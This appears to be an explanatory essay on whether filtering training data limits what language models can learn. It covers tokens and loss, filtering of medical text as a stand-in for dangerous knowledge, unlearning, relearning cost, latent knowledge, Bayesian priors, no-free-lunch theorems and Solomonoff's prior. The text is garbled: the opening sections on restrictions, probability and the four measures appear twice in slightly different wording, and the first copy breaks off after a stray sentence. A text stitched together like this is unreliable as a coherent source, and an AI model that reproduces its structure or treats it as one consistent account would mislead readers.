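# Whether restricting training data limits what a model can learn to express

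## What it means for training data to limit a model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers fit it to a large body of text, the training data, whose contents they choose, rather than writing its rules by hand. Some developers leave out a whole subject because they do not want the model to be competent in it. Some researchers leave out a grammatical construction, or everything written after a certain year, to test whether the model can still work out what they omitted. Whether an omission limits the model depends on the kind of material left out and on how one measures what the model can do.

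### How a model learns from text

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "a man is walking his", to borrow the example in *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019), "dog" ought to get a high probability and "treaty" a very low one. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is the product of the separate steps, with one more factor for the text ending there:

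$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T)=P(\text{end}\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Training on next-token prediction adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gives slightly more probability to the token that actually came next in a passage from the data. The penalty at each step, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about ten bits. Over many passages, training pushes the model towards the training distribution, the probabilities with which different texts appear in the data.

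Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as weeks or months of exposure to billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set, such as a collection of radiological images if the model is to help radiologists. Prompting does not change the model's weights. It changes the probabilities of the words that come next, because these are conditional on the text in the prompt. For example, after "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, milk:", the word "lait" becomes likely in a model that would otherwise have continued in English.

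Most restrictions on training data are applied before pretraining. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers already clean and filter their data at that stage, sometimes to remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Filtering does not prevent a user from later reintroducing that material by fine-tuning or in a prompt, which is one reason to be careful about claiming that a model cannot do something.

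### Four kinds of restriction

A developer can exclude a subject from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from a pretraining corpus and tried to keep biology intact, using medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Such a filter removes facts and much of the vocabulary that goes with them, but it leaves neighbouring subjects and whatever they imply about the missing one.

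Excluding a form or a behaviour is different because nearly all the words stay in the corpus. A corpus without a certain sentence pattern still contains the nouns and verbs that would fill it, and a corpus without abusive text still contains most of the words that abusive people use. Rathi and Radford use this difference to explain why earlier work on toxic language had different results from their own work on medicine. A model that never saw toxic text has still seen the same tokens in innocent contexts, so it has more trouble recognising toxic text than text full of unfamiliar tokens. They offer this as a hypothesis, with some supporting tests.

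A cutoff date removes everything later from the training data, including discoveries, names, phrases and events, but keeps the material people were working from at the time. Text up to 1904, for example, contains much of the physics Einstein had read but not special relativity.

A cap on quality excludes training examples for being too good, whatever their topic. For example, a corpus of chess games played only between weak players shows every rule of chess and many good moves, but no player who finds good moves reliably. Direct evidence, meaning training examples that show the withheld behaviour, is harder to define here than in other cases, because the games contain direct evidence of good moves but not of strong play.

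In practice, small amounts of excluded material often remain in the training data. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on English documents. Some of those documents contained occasional French phrases, typically quoted inside English sentences, and these were enough for its developers to get basic French from the model with a suitable prompt. An experiment that claims to show learning without direct evidence therefore has to establish how much of the excluded material remained in the training data.

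### Why no text is strictly impossible

Older language models could be strictly incapable of producing a sentence. The simplest kind counted how often each word followed another in the data and used the proportions as probabilities, so any sentence containing a word pair that never occurred in the data had probability zero. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* gives "Moby read a book" as an example of such a sentence, and notes that a speech recogniser relying on the model can never transcribe it, however clear the recording. Engineers got round this by "smoothing" the counts, which set aside a little probability for word pairs that were not in the data.

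Neural language models have no such zeros to smooth away. The network produces a score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token gets a positive probability at every step. A finite product of positive numbers is positive, so every finite text also gets a positive probability.

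This holds even for strings of tokens that no training corpus could contain. GPT-2's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, always turns the word "the" into a single token. It also has tokens for "th" and "e", but it never uses that pair to spell "the", so no training data of any size contains that spelling. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that softmax models still give some probability to all such impossible spellings. They regard this as a mistake and correct it by imposing a rule that forbids the spellings, which even infinite data with no examples of them would not have done.

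So strictly speaking nothing is inexpressible. This is less of a victory for the model than it sounds. Take an answer of 100 tokens, and let each of them have probability 0.5 given the ones before. The whole answer has probability

$$0.5^{100}=2^{-100}\approx 7.9\times10^{-31}$$

The probability of this answer is positive but too small to be useful. Someone who drew a billion answers a second would wait on average about 40 trillion years to see it, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

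But the same number also misleads in the opposite direction. A probability of 0.5 per token is high. It means that the model was never very surprised by the answer, and if one picked 100 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the corresponding figure would be about $10^{-470}$. Any particular long text is improbable, including the ones that a model writes all day, because there are so many ways of saying much the same thing. What one wants is the probability of giving *some* acceptable answer, summed over all of them. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, define it in this way: for a given question, $s$ is the total probability of all the responses that a checker would accept, under whatever rules govern the sampling. (Those rules can produce true zeros, for instance by discarding all but the likeliest tokens at each step. That is a choice about sampling, and it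 says nothing about the training data.)

If a model succeeds at a task with probability $s$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-s)^n$. Repeated failure can therefore only put an upper bound on $s$. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails all 8,192 attempts, one can be 95% confident that $s$ is below about 0.00037. Researchers who want to say a model "cannot" do a task have to choose a threshold, and their choices differ. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) counts a task as out of reach when the success rate is below about 0.023, the upper bound established by 128 straight failures. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) puts the threshold between 0.01 and 0.001. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is therefore incapable by the first paper's standard, but capable if the threshold is 0.001.

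The number of attempts allowed per question can even reverse the ranking of two models. On a leg-counting puzzle, Wu and colleagues compared a small model with a version retrained with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. With one attempt per question, the retrained version solved 28% of the questions and the original solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved 40% and the retrained version 30%. Saying which version is better at counting legs therefore requires specifying the number of attempts.

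### Four measures of a limit

Experiments on restricted data mostly use one or another of four measures.

**Unprompted frequency** is how often the behaviour appears when the prompt contains no example or hint of it. It is the natural measure for concerns about what ordinary users will run into, and everything above about thresholds and numbers of attempts applies to it.

**Elicitation in context** tests whether material in the prompt brings out the behaviour. The material can be a few examples that bring out something the weights already contain, as with GPT-2's French, or it can be a page of a textbook that supplies what the weights lack, which tests whether the model can use new information. The second kind of test is important for filtering because many systems look things up as they run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026),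 a study of models that read protein sequences instead of sentences, notes that its results may not apply to models that retrieve related proteins as part of their input, since retrieval could bring back viral proteins missing from training.

**Relearning cost** is the amount of further training data or computation needed to bring the restricted model up to the level of an unrestricted one. Rathi and Radford measure it by fine-tuning each restricted model on medical text until its loss on such text matches that of a model with unfiltered pretraining, using the learning rate that gets there fastest. This is roughly how much training an adversary with a copy of the weights would need to do. It leaves out the work of finding the data, which the protein study also excludes because most of the relevant sequences are public. For other subjects, finding the data may be harder than training on it.

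**Effective-compute slowdown** is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on the withheld subject. To estimate the latter, researchers train unfiltered models of increasing size, plot their loss on that subject against training compute, and find where the curve reaches the filtered model's loss. If an unfiltered model would need a hundredth of the compute, the slowdown is 100.

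These measures can disagree. GPT-2's French scores close to zero on unprompted frequency but clearly above zero on elicitation. Unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress knowledge a model already has, provides a starker example. In Rathi and Radford's comparison, the unlearned model began with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so by that measure it was the most limited. But it needed less fine-tuning data to catch up than any of them did, apparently because unlearning had only lightly suppressed the knowledge and not removed it.

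Slowdown is based on loss, which is only a proxy for ability. One variant of filtering switches off the loss on medical tokens during training, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a loss-based test favours it. They therefore added exam questions and free-form answers. The measures also do not suit all four restrictions equally well. Slowdown and relearning cost work well for a missing subject, where an unrestricted model is available for comparison. For a quality cap, it is usually more useful to compare the model's play with the best play in its data.

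### Knowing something and being disposed to say it

A model may fail to produce an answer because its weights do not encode it, or because they encode it but the model is not disposed to give it. The unlearned model suggests this distinction, which the four measures only partly capture.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model knows a fact by pairing right answers with wrong ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can be external, based on the probabilities the model assigns to the words, or internal, based on a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is correct. They trained the classifier on one set of questions and tested it on roughly 1,700 others, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. In all three models, the internal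 score revealed more knowledge than any external score, by 40% on average in relative terms. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question in the study was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples, yet the classifier ranked it first. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared in 1,000 samples but the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer.

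I would not lean on the exact percentages.

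## What it means for training data to limit a model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers fit it to a large body of text they choose, called the training data, rather than writing its rules by hand. Some developers leave out a whole subject because they do not want the model to be competent in it. Some researchers leave out a grammatical construction, or everything written after a certain year, to find out whether the model still learns what is missing. Whether a gap in the data causes a gap in the model's abilities depends on the kind of gap and on how those abilities are measured.

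### How a model learns from text

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "a man is walking his", to borrow the example in *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019), "dog" ought to get a high probability and "treaty" a very low one. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is the product of the separate steps, with one more factor for the text ending there:

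$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T)=P(\text{end}\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Training on next-token prediction compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a passage from the data, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make that token slightly more probable. The penalty at each step, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for one in a thousand. Over many passages, this pushes the model towards the training distribution, the probabilities with which different texts appear in the data.

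Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as weeks or months of exposure to billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set, such as a collection of radiological images. Prompting shifts the model's probabilities, which are conditional on the text the user supplies, without changing any weights. For example, after "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, milk:", the word "lait" becomes likely in a model that would otherwise have continued in English.

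Most restrictions act before pretraining. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers already clean and filter their data at that stage, and that one use of filtering is to remove examples containing dangerous knowledge. Filtering does not prevent a later user from putting the same material back through fine-tuning or a prompt, which is one reason to be careful about claiming that a model cannot do something.

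### Four kinds of restriction

A developer can exclude a subject from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from a pretraining corpus while trying to keep biology intact, using medicine as a proxy for knowledge that would be dangerous if misused. Such a filter removes facts and much of the vocabulary that goes with them, but it leaves the neighbouring subjects and whatever they imply about the missing one.

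Excluding a form or a behaviour from training data differs from excluding a subject, because nearly all the words stay. A corpus without a certain sentence pattern still contains the nouns and verbs that would fill it, and a corpus without abusive text still contains most of the words that abusive people use. Rathi and Radford use this difference when discussing earlier work, in which models trained on little toxic text were worse at recognising it. They argue that such a model has been trained on the same tokens in innocent contexts, so toxic sentences are not unfamiliar to it in the way that medical text is to a model never trained on medical text.

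A cutoff date removes all later discoveries, names, turns of phrase and events from the training data but leaves the material people were working from at the time. Text up to 1904, for example, includes a good deal of the physics Einstein had read, but not special relativity.

A cap on quality filters training data by how good it is, not by topic. For example, a corpus containing only chess games between weak players could still show every rule of chess and many good moves, since weak players find some, but no player in it would find them reliably. This makes it harder than with other restrictions to say what counts as direct evidence, meaning training examples that show the withheld behaviour. The corpus would contain direct evidence of individual good moves, but none of its games would be direct evidence of strong play.

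Material excluded from training data often remains in small amounts. Rathi and Radford recall the case of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on English documents. Some of those documents contained a little French, such as a saying the writer quoted mid-sentence, and this was enough for the developers to get basic French from the model with a suitable prompt. An experiment that claims to show learning without direct evidence therefore has to establish how much of that evidence remained in the training data.

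### Why no text is strictly impossible

Older language models could be strictly incapable of producing some sentences. The simplest kind counted how often each word followed another in the training data and used the proportions as probabilities, so any sentence containing a word pair that never occurred in the data had probability zero. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* gives the example "Moby read a book", which gets probability zero from such a model, and notes that a speech recogniser relying on the model can never transcribe the sentence, however clear the recording. Engineers avoided this by "smoothing" the counts, setting aside a little probability for word pairs that were missing from the data.

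Neural language models have no such zeros to smooth away. The network produces a score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so every finite text also has a positive probability.

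Absence from the training data does not stop a model from assigning probability to a string, even when no training corpus could contain it. GPT-2's tokenizer, the routine that cuts text into tokens, always turns "the" into a single token. It also has tokens for "th" and "e", but it never spells the word with those two, so that spelling never appears in the training data. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that softmax models still give some probability to all such spellings. The paper treats this as a mistake and corrects it by imposing a rule that forbids them.

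So strictly speaking nothing is inexpressible, though this is worth less than it sounds. Take an answer of 100 tokens, and let each of them have probability 0.5 given the ones before. The whole answer has probability

$$0.5^{100}=2^{-100}\approx 7.9\times10^{-31}$$

Someone who drew a billion answers a second would wait about 40 trillion years on average to see this one, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

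But the same number also misleads in the opposite direction. A probability of 0.5 per token is high. It means that no single step of the answer was much of a surprise, and for 100 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 the corresponding figure would be about $10^{-470}$. Any particular long text is improbable, including the ones that a model writes all day, because there are so many ways of saying much the same thing. What one wants is the probability of *some* acceptable answer, summed over all of them. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, define it in this way: for a given question, $s$ is the total probability of all the responses that a checker would accept, under whatever rules govern the sampling. (Those rules can produce true zeros, for instance by discarding all but the likeliest tokens at each step. That is a choice about sampling and has nothing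 to do with the training data.)

If a model succeeds at a task with probability $s$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-s)^n$. Repeated failure can therefore only put an upper bound on $s$. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 8,192 times out of 8,192, one can be 95% confident that $s$ is below about 0.00037. Researchers who want to write that a model "cannot" do a task have to choose a threshold for $s$, and they choose different ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) counts a task as out of reach when the success rate is below about 0.023, the upper bound that 128 straight failures can establish. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) puts the threshold between 0.01 and 0.001. A model that succeeds once in 200 tries would count as incapable with a threshold of 0.023 but capable with one of 0.001.

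Which of two models is better at a task can depend on how many attempts each gets per question. On a leg-counting task, Wu and colleagues compared a small model with a version of it that had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. With one attempt per question, the retrained version solved 28% of the questions and the original solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the retrained version solved 30% and the original solved 40%.

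### Four measures of a limit

The most obvious measure is unprompted frequency, or how often the behaviour appears when the prompt contains no example or hint of it. This measure suits a developer who worries about what ordinary users will run into, but it has all the problems with thresholds and numbers of attempts.

Another question is whether material in the prompt brings out the behaviour. A few examples can bring out something the weights already contain, as with GPT-2's French, while a page of a textbook can supply what the weights lack and test whether the model can use it. Systems that look things up as they run get such pages all the time. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models that process protein sequences, cautions that filtering may do less in models that retrieve related proteins as part of their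 input, since retrieval could reintroduce the viral proteins missing from training.

Relearning cost is the amount of further training data or computation a restricted model needs to match an unrestricted one. Rathi and Radford measure it by fine-tuning each model on medical text, at the learning rate that gets there fastest, until its loss on such text equals that of a model with unfiltered pretraining. This is roughly how much training an adversary with a copy of the weights would have to do. It doesn't include the work of finding the data. The protein study also leaves this out, on the grounds that most of the relevant sequences are public, but acknowledges that this may not be true of other kinds of data.

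Effective-compute slowdown compares the filtered model with weaker unfiltered ones. Researchers train a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and plot their loss on the withheld subject against their training compute. They then use the curve to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on that subject. If it would need a hundredth of the compute the filtered model used, the slowdown is 100.

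These measures can disagree. GPT-2 would presumably have written almost no French unprompted, yet the right prompt produced some. Unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress knowledge a model has already acquired, provides a starker example. In Rathi and Radford's comparison, the unlearned model began with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so by that measure it was the most limited. But at the largest size they tried, it then caught up with less fine-tuning data than any of the filtered models needed.

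Slowdown also has a weakness, because it is based on loss, which is only a proxy for ability. One variant of filtering switches off the loss on medical tokens during training. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a loss-based test favours this variant, so they added exam questions and free-form answers. The measures also don't suit all four restrictions equally well. Slowdown and relearning cost suit a missing subject, where an unrestricted model is available for comparison. For a quality cap, it is usually more useful to know how the model's play compares with the best play in its data.

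### Knowing something and being disposed to say it

A model may fail to produce an answer because its weights don't encode it, or because they do but the model is unlikely to output it. The unlearned model seems to be an example of the second.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made this distinction measurable. They define how well a model knows a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. The score can be external, computed from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, or internal, computed by a simple classifier that uses the model's intermediate computations to estimate whether an answer is correct. They trained the classifier on one set of questions and tested it on roughly 1,700 others, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. In all three models they tested, the internal score showed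 more knowledge than any external one, by a relative average of 40%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples, yet the classifier ranked it first. For 9% of the questions, no correct answer appeared in 1,000 samples, but the internal score still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

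The percentages warrant some caution because the models were small, with seven to nine billion weights, and a single wrong label on a candidate answer can change whether a model is counted as knowing a fact perfectly. But the existence of the gap is enough to show that a model's failure to state a fact is weak evidence that it doesn't know it.

A model can also be disposed to answer without having the knowledge to do so. When Rathi and Radford asked one of their medically filtered models about bone cysts, it replied, in the style of a health website, that they are a type of bacteria. Filtering out a subject is meant to remove knowledge, whereas leaving out a behaviour may change only what the model tends to do. How often a model does something unprompted cannot distinguish these two effects. The amount of training needed to relearn a capability is better evidence, since one that returns after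 very little training was probably there before. This is not certain, because a model that has learned biology will pick up medicine quickly even if it does not yet know any.

### Two simple views

One simple view is that a model can only recombine pieces of its training data. Rathi and Radford come close to it when they write that "model capabilities directly distill their training corpora". If this view is right, a filter that removes all the direct evidence about a subject should keep the model from learning it, and relearning the subject should take about as much training as learning it from scratch. But what the view rules out depends on how large the pieces are. If they are tokens, it rules out nothing, since every text is a recombination of tokens. It is false if the pieces are whole sentences, because models constantly write new ones. The versions worth testing are in between, with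 facts, constructions or steps of an argument as the pieces.

The rival view is that a capable learner will reconstruct whatever the filter removed. Ordinary text contains a lot of indirect evidence, meaning examples that do not show the withheld material but make it more or less probable, and a better learner infers more from it. Rathi and Radford raise a milder form of this worry about their own method, that a sufficiently large model might acquire a dangerous capability from the few samples the filter misses or from a few examples in its prompt. If the rival view is right, the slowdowns caused by filtering should shrink as models grow, and filtering can at best delay what a model learns.

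If developers delete the only document in a corpus that gives the winning number of a lottery draw, no learner can recover the number, because nothing in the other documents bears on it. A learner could derive a deleted theorem, however, if all its premises remain in the corpus. Most of what developers want to withhold falls between these two cases, and how much a learner can recover depends on how strongly the remaining text bears on the missing part.

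## What Bayesian theory says about behaviour absent from the data

Bayesian probability theory gives a way to calculate how strongly the remaining text bears on the missing part. It describes learning as reweighting rival hypotheses, and it assigns a definite probability to behaviour the learner never saw. Much of that probability comes from assumptions the learner held before seeing any data. This learner is ideal, and whether trained networks resemble it is an empirical question covered in a later section.

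### Bayes' rule and the posterior prediction

A hypothesis $h$ is any complete rule for assigning probabilities to observations. The words "model" and "environment" express the same idea at other levels of abstraction, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, assumes that exactly one of them is right, and gives each a prior $P(h)$, its weight before any data. The priors add up to one. When data $D$ arrive, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

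$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(D\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The likelihood, $P(D\mid h)$, is the probability of the data if $h$ is right. The denominator adds up the same product for every hypothesis $h'$ in the set, so that the new weights also sum to one. The posterior, $P(h\mid D)$, is the weight of $h$ after the data. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, someone passes an apartment block surrounded by police cars and an ambulance. A burglary, a murder and a drug raid would all explain the scene, but the passer-by does not find them equally plausible to begin with. Those starting weights are the priors.

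To predict, the learner averages over the hypotheses:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_h p(y\mid x,h)\,p(h\mid D)$$

Here $x$ is a new input, $y$ is a possible output, and $p(y\mid x,h)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$ if hypothesis $h$ is true. For a language model, $x$ would be a prompt and $y$ a continuation. This average is the posterior prediction, and it does not require the learner to decide which hypothesis is true. It is defined for every input that the hypotheses cover, including inputs that resemble nothing in $D$ and inputs that someone deliberately kept out of the data.

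### A learner that has seen only even numbers

Suppose a learner has to work out a rule that turns one whole number into another, and every training example has an even input: 2 becomes 3, 8 becomes 9, 40 becomes 41. Hypothesis 1 is "add 1 to every number". Hypothesis 2 is "add 1 to even numbers and leave odd ones alone". Each gives every training output a probability of one, so the likelihoods are equal and cancel:

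$$\frac{P(h_1\mid D)}{P(h_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid h_1)}{P(D\mid h_2)}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

(This assumes that whoever chose the even inputs did so without regard to the rule. The way samples were chosen can itself be evidence, which is the subject of the next section.)

Only the prior can separate the two. Hypothesis 2 takes longer to write down because it has to distinguish even from odd inputs. If it takes 10 more bits, and the learner's prior halves with each extra bit, hypothesis 1 starts with $2^{10}=1024$ times the probability of hypothesis 2. The data leave this ratio unchanged, so the posterior of hypothesis 1 is $1024/1025$, or about 0.999. For the input 7, the learner therefore gives the output 8 a probability of $1024/1025$ and the output 7 a probability of $1/1025$, although it has never seen an odd input.

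That confidence depends on the language in which the learner measures a hypothesis's length. In a language where "even" and "odd" were basic words and "every number" needed a long definition, hypothesis 2 could be 10 bits shorter, and the learner would be just as sure, from the same data, that 7 stays 7.

The probability of 8 also depends on the number of competing hypotheses. A rule with an exception for odd numbers could double them, square them or replace them with zero. If 1,024 such rules each take 10 extra bits to describe, and all of them give an answer other than 8 for the number 7, their combined weight equals that of hypothesis 1 and the probability of 8 drops to one half. With 3,072 of them it drops to one quarter, even though "add 1 to every number" is still 1,024 times more probable than any other single hypothesis. A learner that adopted only its most probable hypothesis (the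 maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) would answer 8 with certainty in all of these cases. Averaging over the posterior and using only its most probable hypothesis can therefore give very different predictions about withheld behaviour, even when their predictions on the training data are identical.

### Priors under which nothing carries over

A learner with a different prior might believe that a separate fair coin flip decided, for each input, whether the rule adds 1 or leaves the number alone. After a million even examples, it knows what the rule does to those million numbers, but the probability that 7 becomes 8 is still exactly one half. Under this prior, the joint probability of the data and the output for 7 is the product of their separate probabilities, so conditioning on the data doesn't change the probability of the output for 7.

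This prior gives equal weight to every possible assignment of outputs to inputs, and David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s concern what follows from it. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) contains a case small enough to check by hand. With three yes-or-no outcomes to predict, there are eight possible situations. Any algorithm whatever gets everything right in one of them, gets a third wrong in three, gets two thirds wrong in three, and gets everything wrong in the last. If the eight are equally likely, the expected error is

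$$\frac{1\cdot 0+3\cdot\tfrac13+3\cdot\tfrac23+1\cdot 1}{8}=\frac12$$

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains why no binary classifier can beat chance, on average, on points outside its training set if every possible labelling of those points counts equally. If the classifier's predictions are all correct under one labelling, they are all wrong under the reverse labelling, so its average accuracy across the two is 50%.

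Many researchers choose between algorithms by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, test each candidate on it and keep the one with the fewest errors. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares this with keeping the candidate that makes the *most* errors. The two methods have the same average performance on inputs outside the training set if all possible target functions are weighted equally.

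Rathmanner and Hutter think that the uniform assumption is misguided for any real situation. If every raven so far has been black, nobody seriously holds that the next is as likely to be white or half-and-half. Wolpert would not disagree, since he does not advocate the uniform distribution either. He uses it as a tool for proving something about the other distributions, and the result he considers fundamental is a formula for the error $c$ that a learner makes outside its training data $d$:

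$$P(c\mid d)=\iint M_{c,d}(f,h)\;P(f\mid d)\;P(h\mid d)\;df\,dh$$

$P(h\mid d)$ is the probability that the learner guesses $h$ after seeing the data $d$, and $P(f\mid d)$ is the probability that the true target is $f$ given the same data. The matrix $M$ depends on how one scores a guess $h$ when the truth is $f$. A learner generalises well to the extent that $P(h\mid d)$ matches $P(f\mid d)$. Nothing inside the learner can guarantee that match, because $P(f\mid d)$ describes the world.

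Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a bias towards simple hypotheses is universal enough to work in every interesting domain without specialised knowledge. Wolpert answers that this replaces the uniform prior with another particular prior, and that the no-free-lunch theorems never ruled out an advantage under a particular prior. He seems right about the logic, but his reply leaves open whether problems in the world tend to have short descriptions, as Lattimore and Hutter's argument requires. To justify preferring one algorithm, one must specify how the world departs from uniformity, not just that it does, because Wolpert shows that all algorithms also perform equally well when averaged evenly over all possible *distributions* of problems.

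Many of the guarantees in learning theory concern average error over the whole input space, including the training points, and Wolpert warns against reading them as guarantees about points outside the training set. Similarly, a low loss on fresh text from a filtered corpus is evidence about more text from that corpus, but it is evidence about the subject the filter removed only with a further assumption connecting the two.

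### How much the data reveal about an unseen case

Mutual information measures that connection. Let $Y$ be the output for an input that is missing from the data. The mutual information between the data and $Y$ is

$$I(D;Y)=\sum_{D,\,y}p(D,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(D,y)}{p(D)\,p(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all data sets the learner might have received and all possible outputs, and the probabilities come from the learner's prior. It is the average number of bits by which the data reduce uncertainty about $Y$. It equals zero exactly when the data and $Y$ are independent, as they are under the prior with a separate coin for each input.

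It is also zero in the even-numbers example, which may be surprising given the result of $1024/1025$. Because the learner considered only those two hypotheses, it knew in advance what every even example would look like. It therefore learned nothing from the examples, and was as sure about 7 before seeing them as it was afterwards.

Data on even numbers become informative when the hypotheses disagree about even numbers too. Consider a learner with these four:

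| Rule for even inputs | Rule for odd inputs | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| add 1 | add 1 | 1024/2050 |
| add 2 | add 2 | 1024/2050 |
| add 1 | add 2 | 1/2050 |
| add 2 | add 1 | 1/2050 |

Before any data, the probability that the rule adds 1 to the number 7 is $1025/2050$, or one half. When the learner sees that 2 becomes 3, this rules out the second and fourth rows and raises the probability to $1024/1025$. This single example, with an even input, removes about 0.99 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about odd inputs. Further even examples provide no more information about odd inputs.

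In Bayesian terms, data give indirect evidence about an unseen case when the prior contains hypotheses that tie it to seen cases, and the data select among those hypotheses. A lottery number deleted from a corpus has no such ties to the remaining text, so that text gives no evidence about it. If the prior correctly describes how the world picks its rules, the mutual information between the corpus and the missing case limits what any algorithm could learn about that case, because an algorithm can only transform the data and cannot add information to them. This limit depends on the prior as well as the corpus, so no single figure describes how much a corpus reveals about a missing subject.

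### Solomonoff's prior and its error bound

Ray Solomonoff, in a paper of 1964, proposed a prior meant to serve for every prediction problem at once. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits as its program. Some of these programs will print a string that begins with $x$. Solomonoff took the probability of $x$ to be the chance that this happens, which Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, writes as

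$$P_M(x)=\sum_k 2^{-|S_k|}$$

Each $S_k$ is a program with no surplus bits at its end whose output begins with $x$, and $|S_k|$ is its length in bits. A program that is 10 bits longer gets $1/1024$ of the weight, so this extends the prior from the even-numbers example to all computer programs. Some programs print part of $x$ and then run forever without printing more. To correct for them, Solomonoff rescales the probabilities of the next bit so that they sum to 1. No computer can evaluate the sum over programs exactly, so the method is an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

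Its appeal lies in an error bound. Suppose that some process $\mu$ generates a sequence of zeros and ones, possibly with randomness of its own, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. At each step, compare Solomonoff's probability $P$ that the next bit is 1 with the probability according to $\mu$, and square the difference. Up to a constant that depends on the choice of computer, the expected total over the whole sequence satisfies

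$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{m}\bigl(P(1\mid x_1\dots x_m)-\mu(1\mid x_1\dots x_m)\bigr)^2\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Solomonoff's predictor is in effect an average over all computable processes, and $\mu$ is one of them, with a weight $w_\mu$ of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. An average of non-negative numbers is at least as large as any one of its weighted terms, so $P(x)\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives the rest from this inequality. The logarithm of $\mu(x)/P(x)$ is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, which is $K(\mu)\ln 2$. That logarithm is a sum of one term for each step, and the expected value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a choice between two symbols, the squared difference is at most half the KL divergence, which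 gives the factor of one half.

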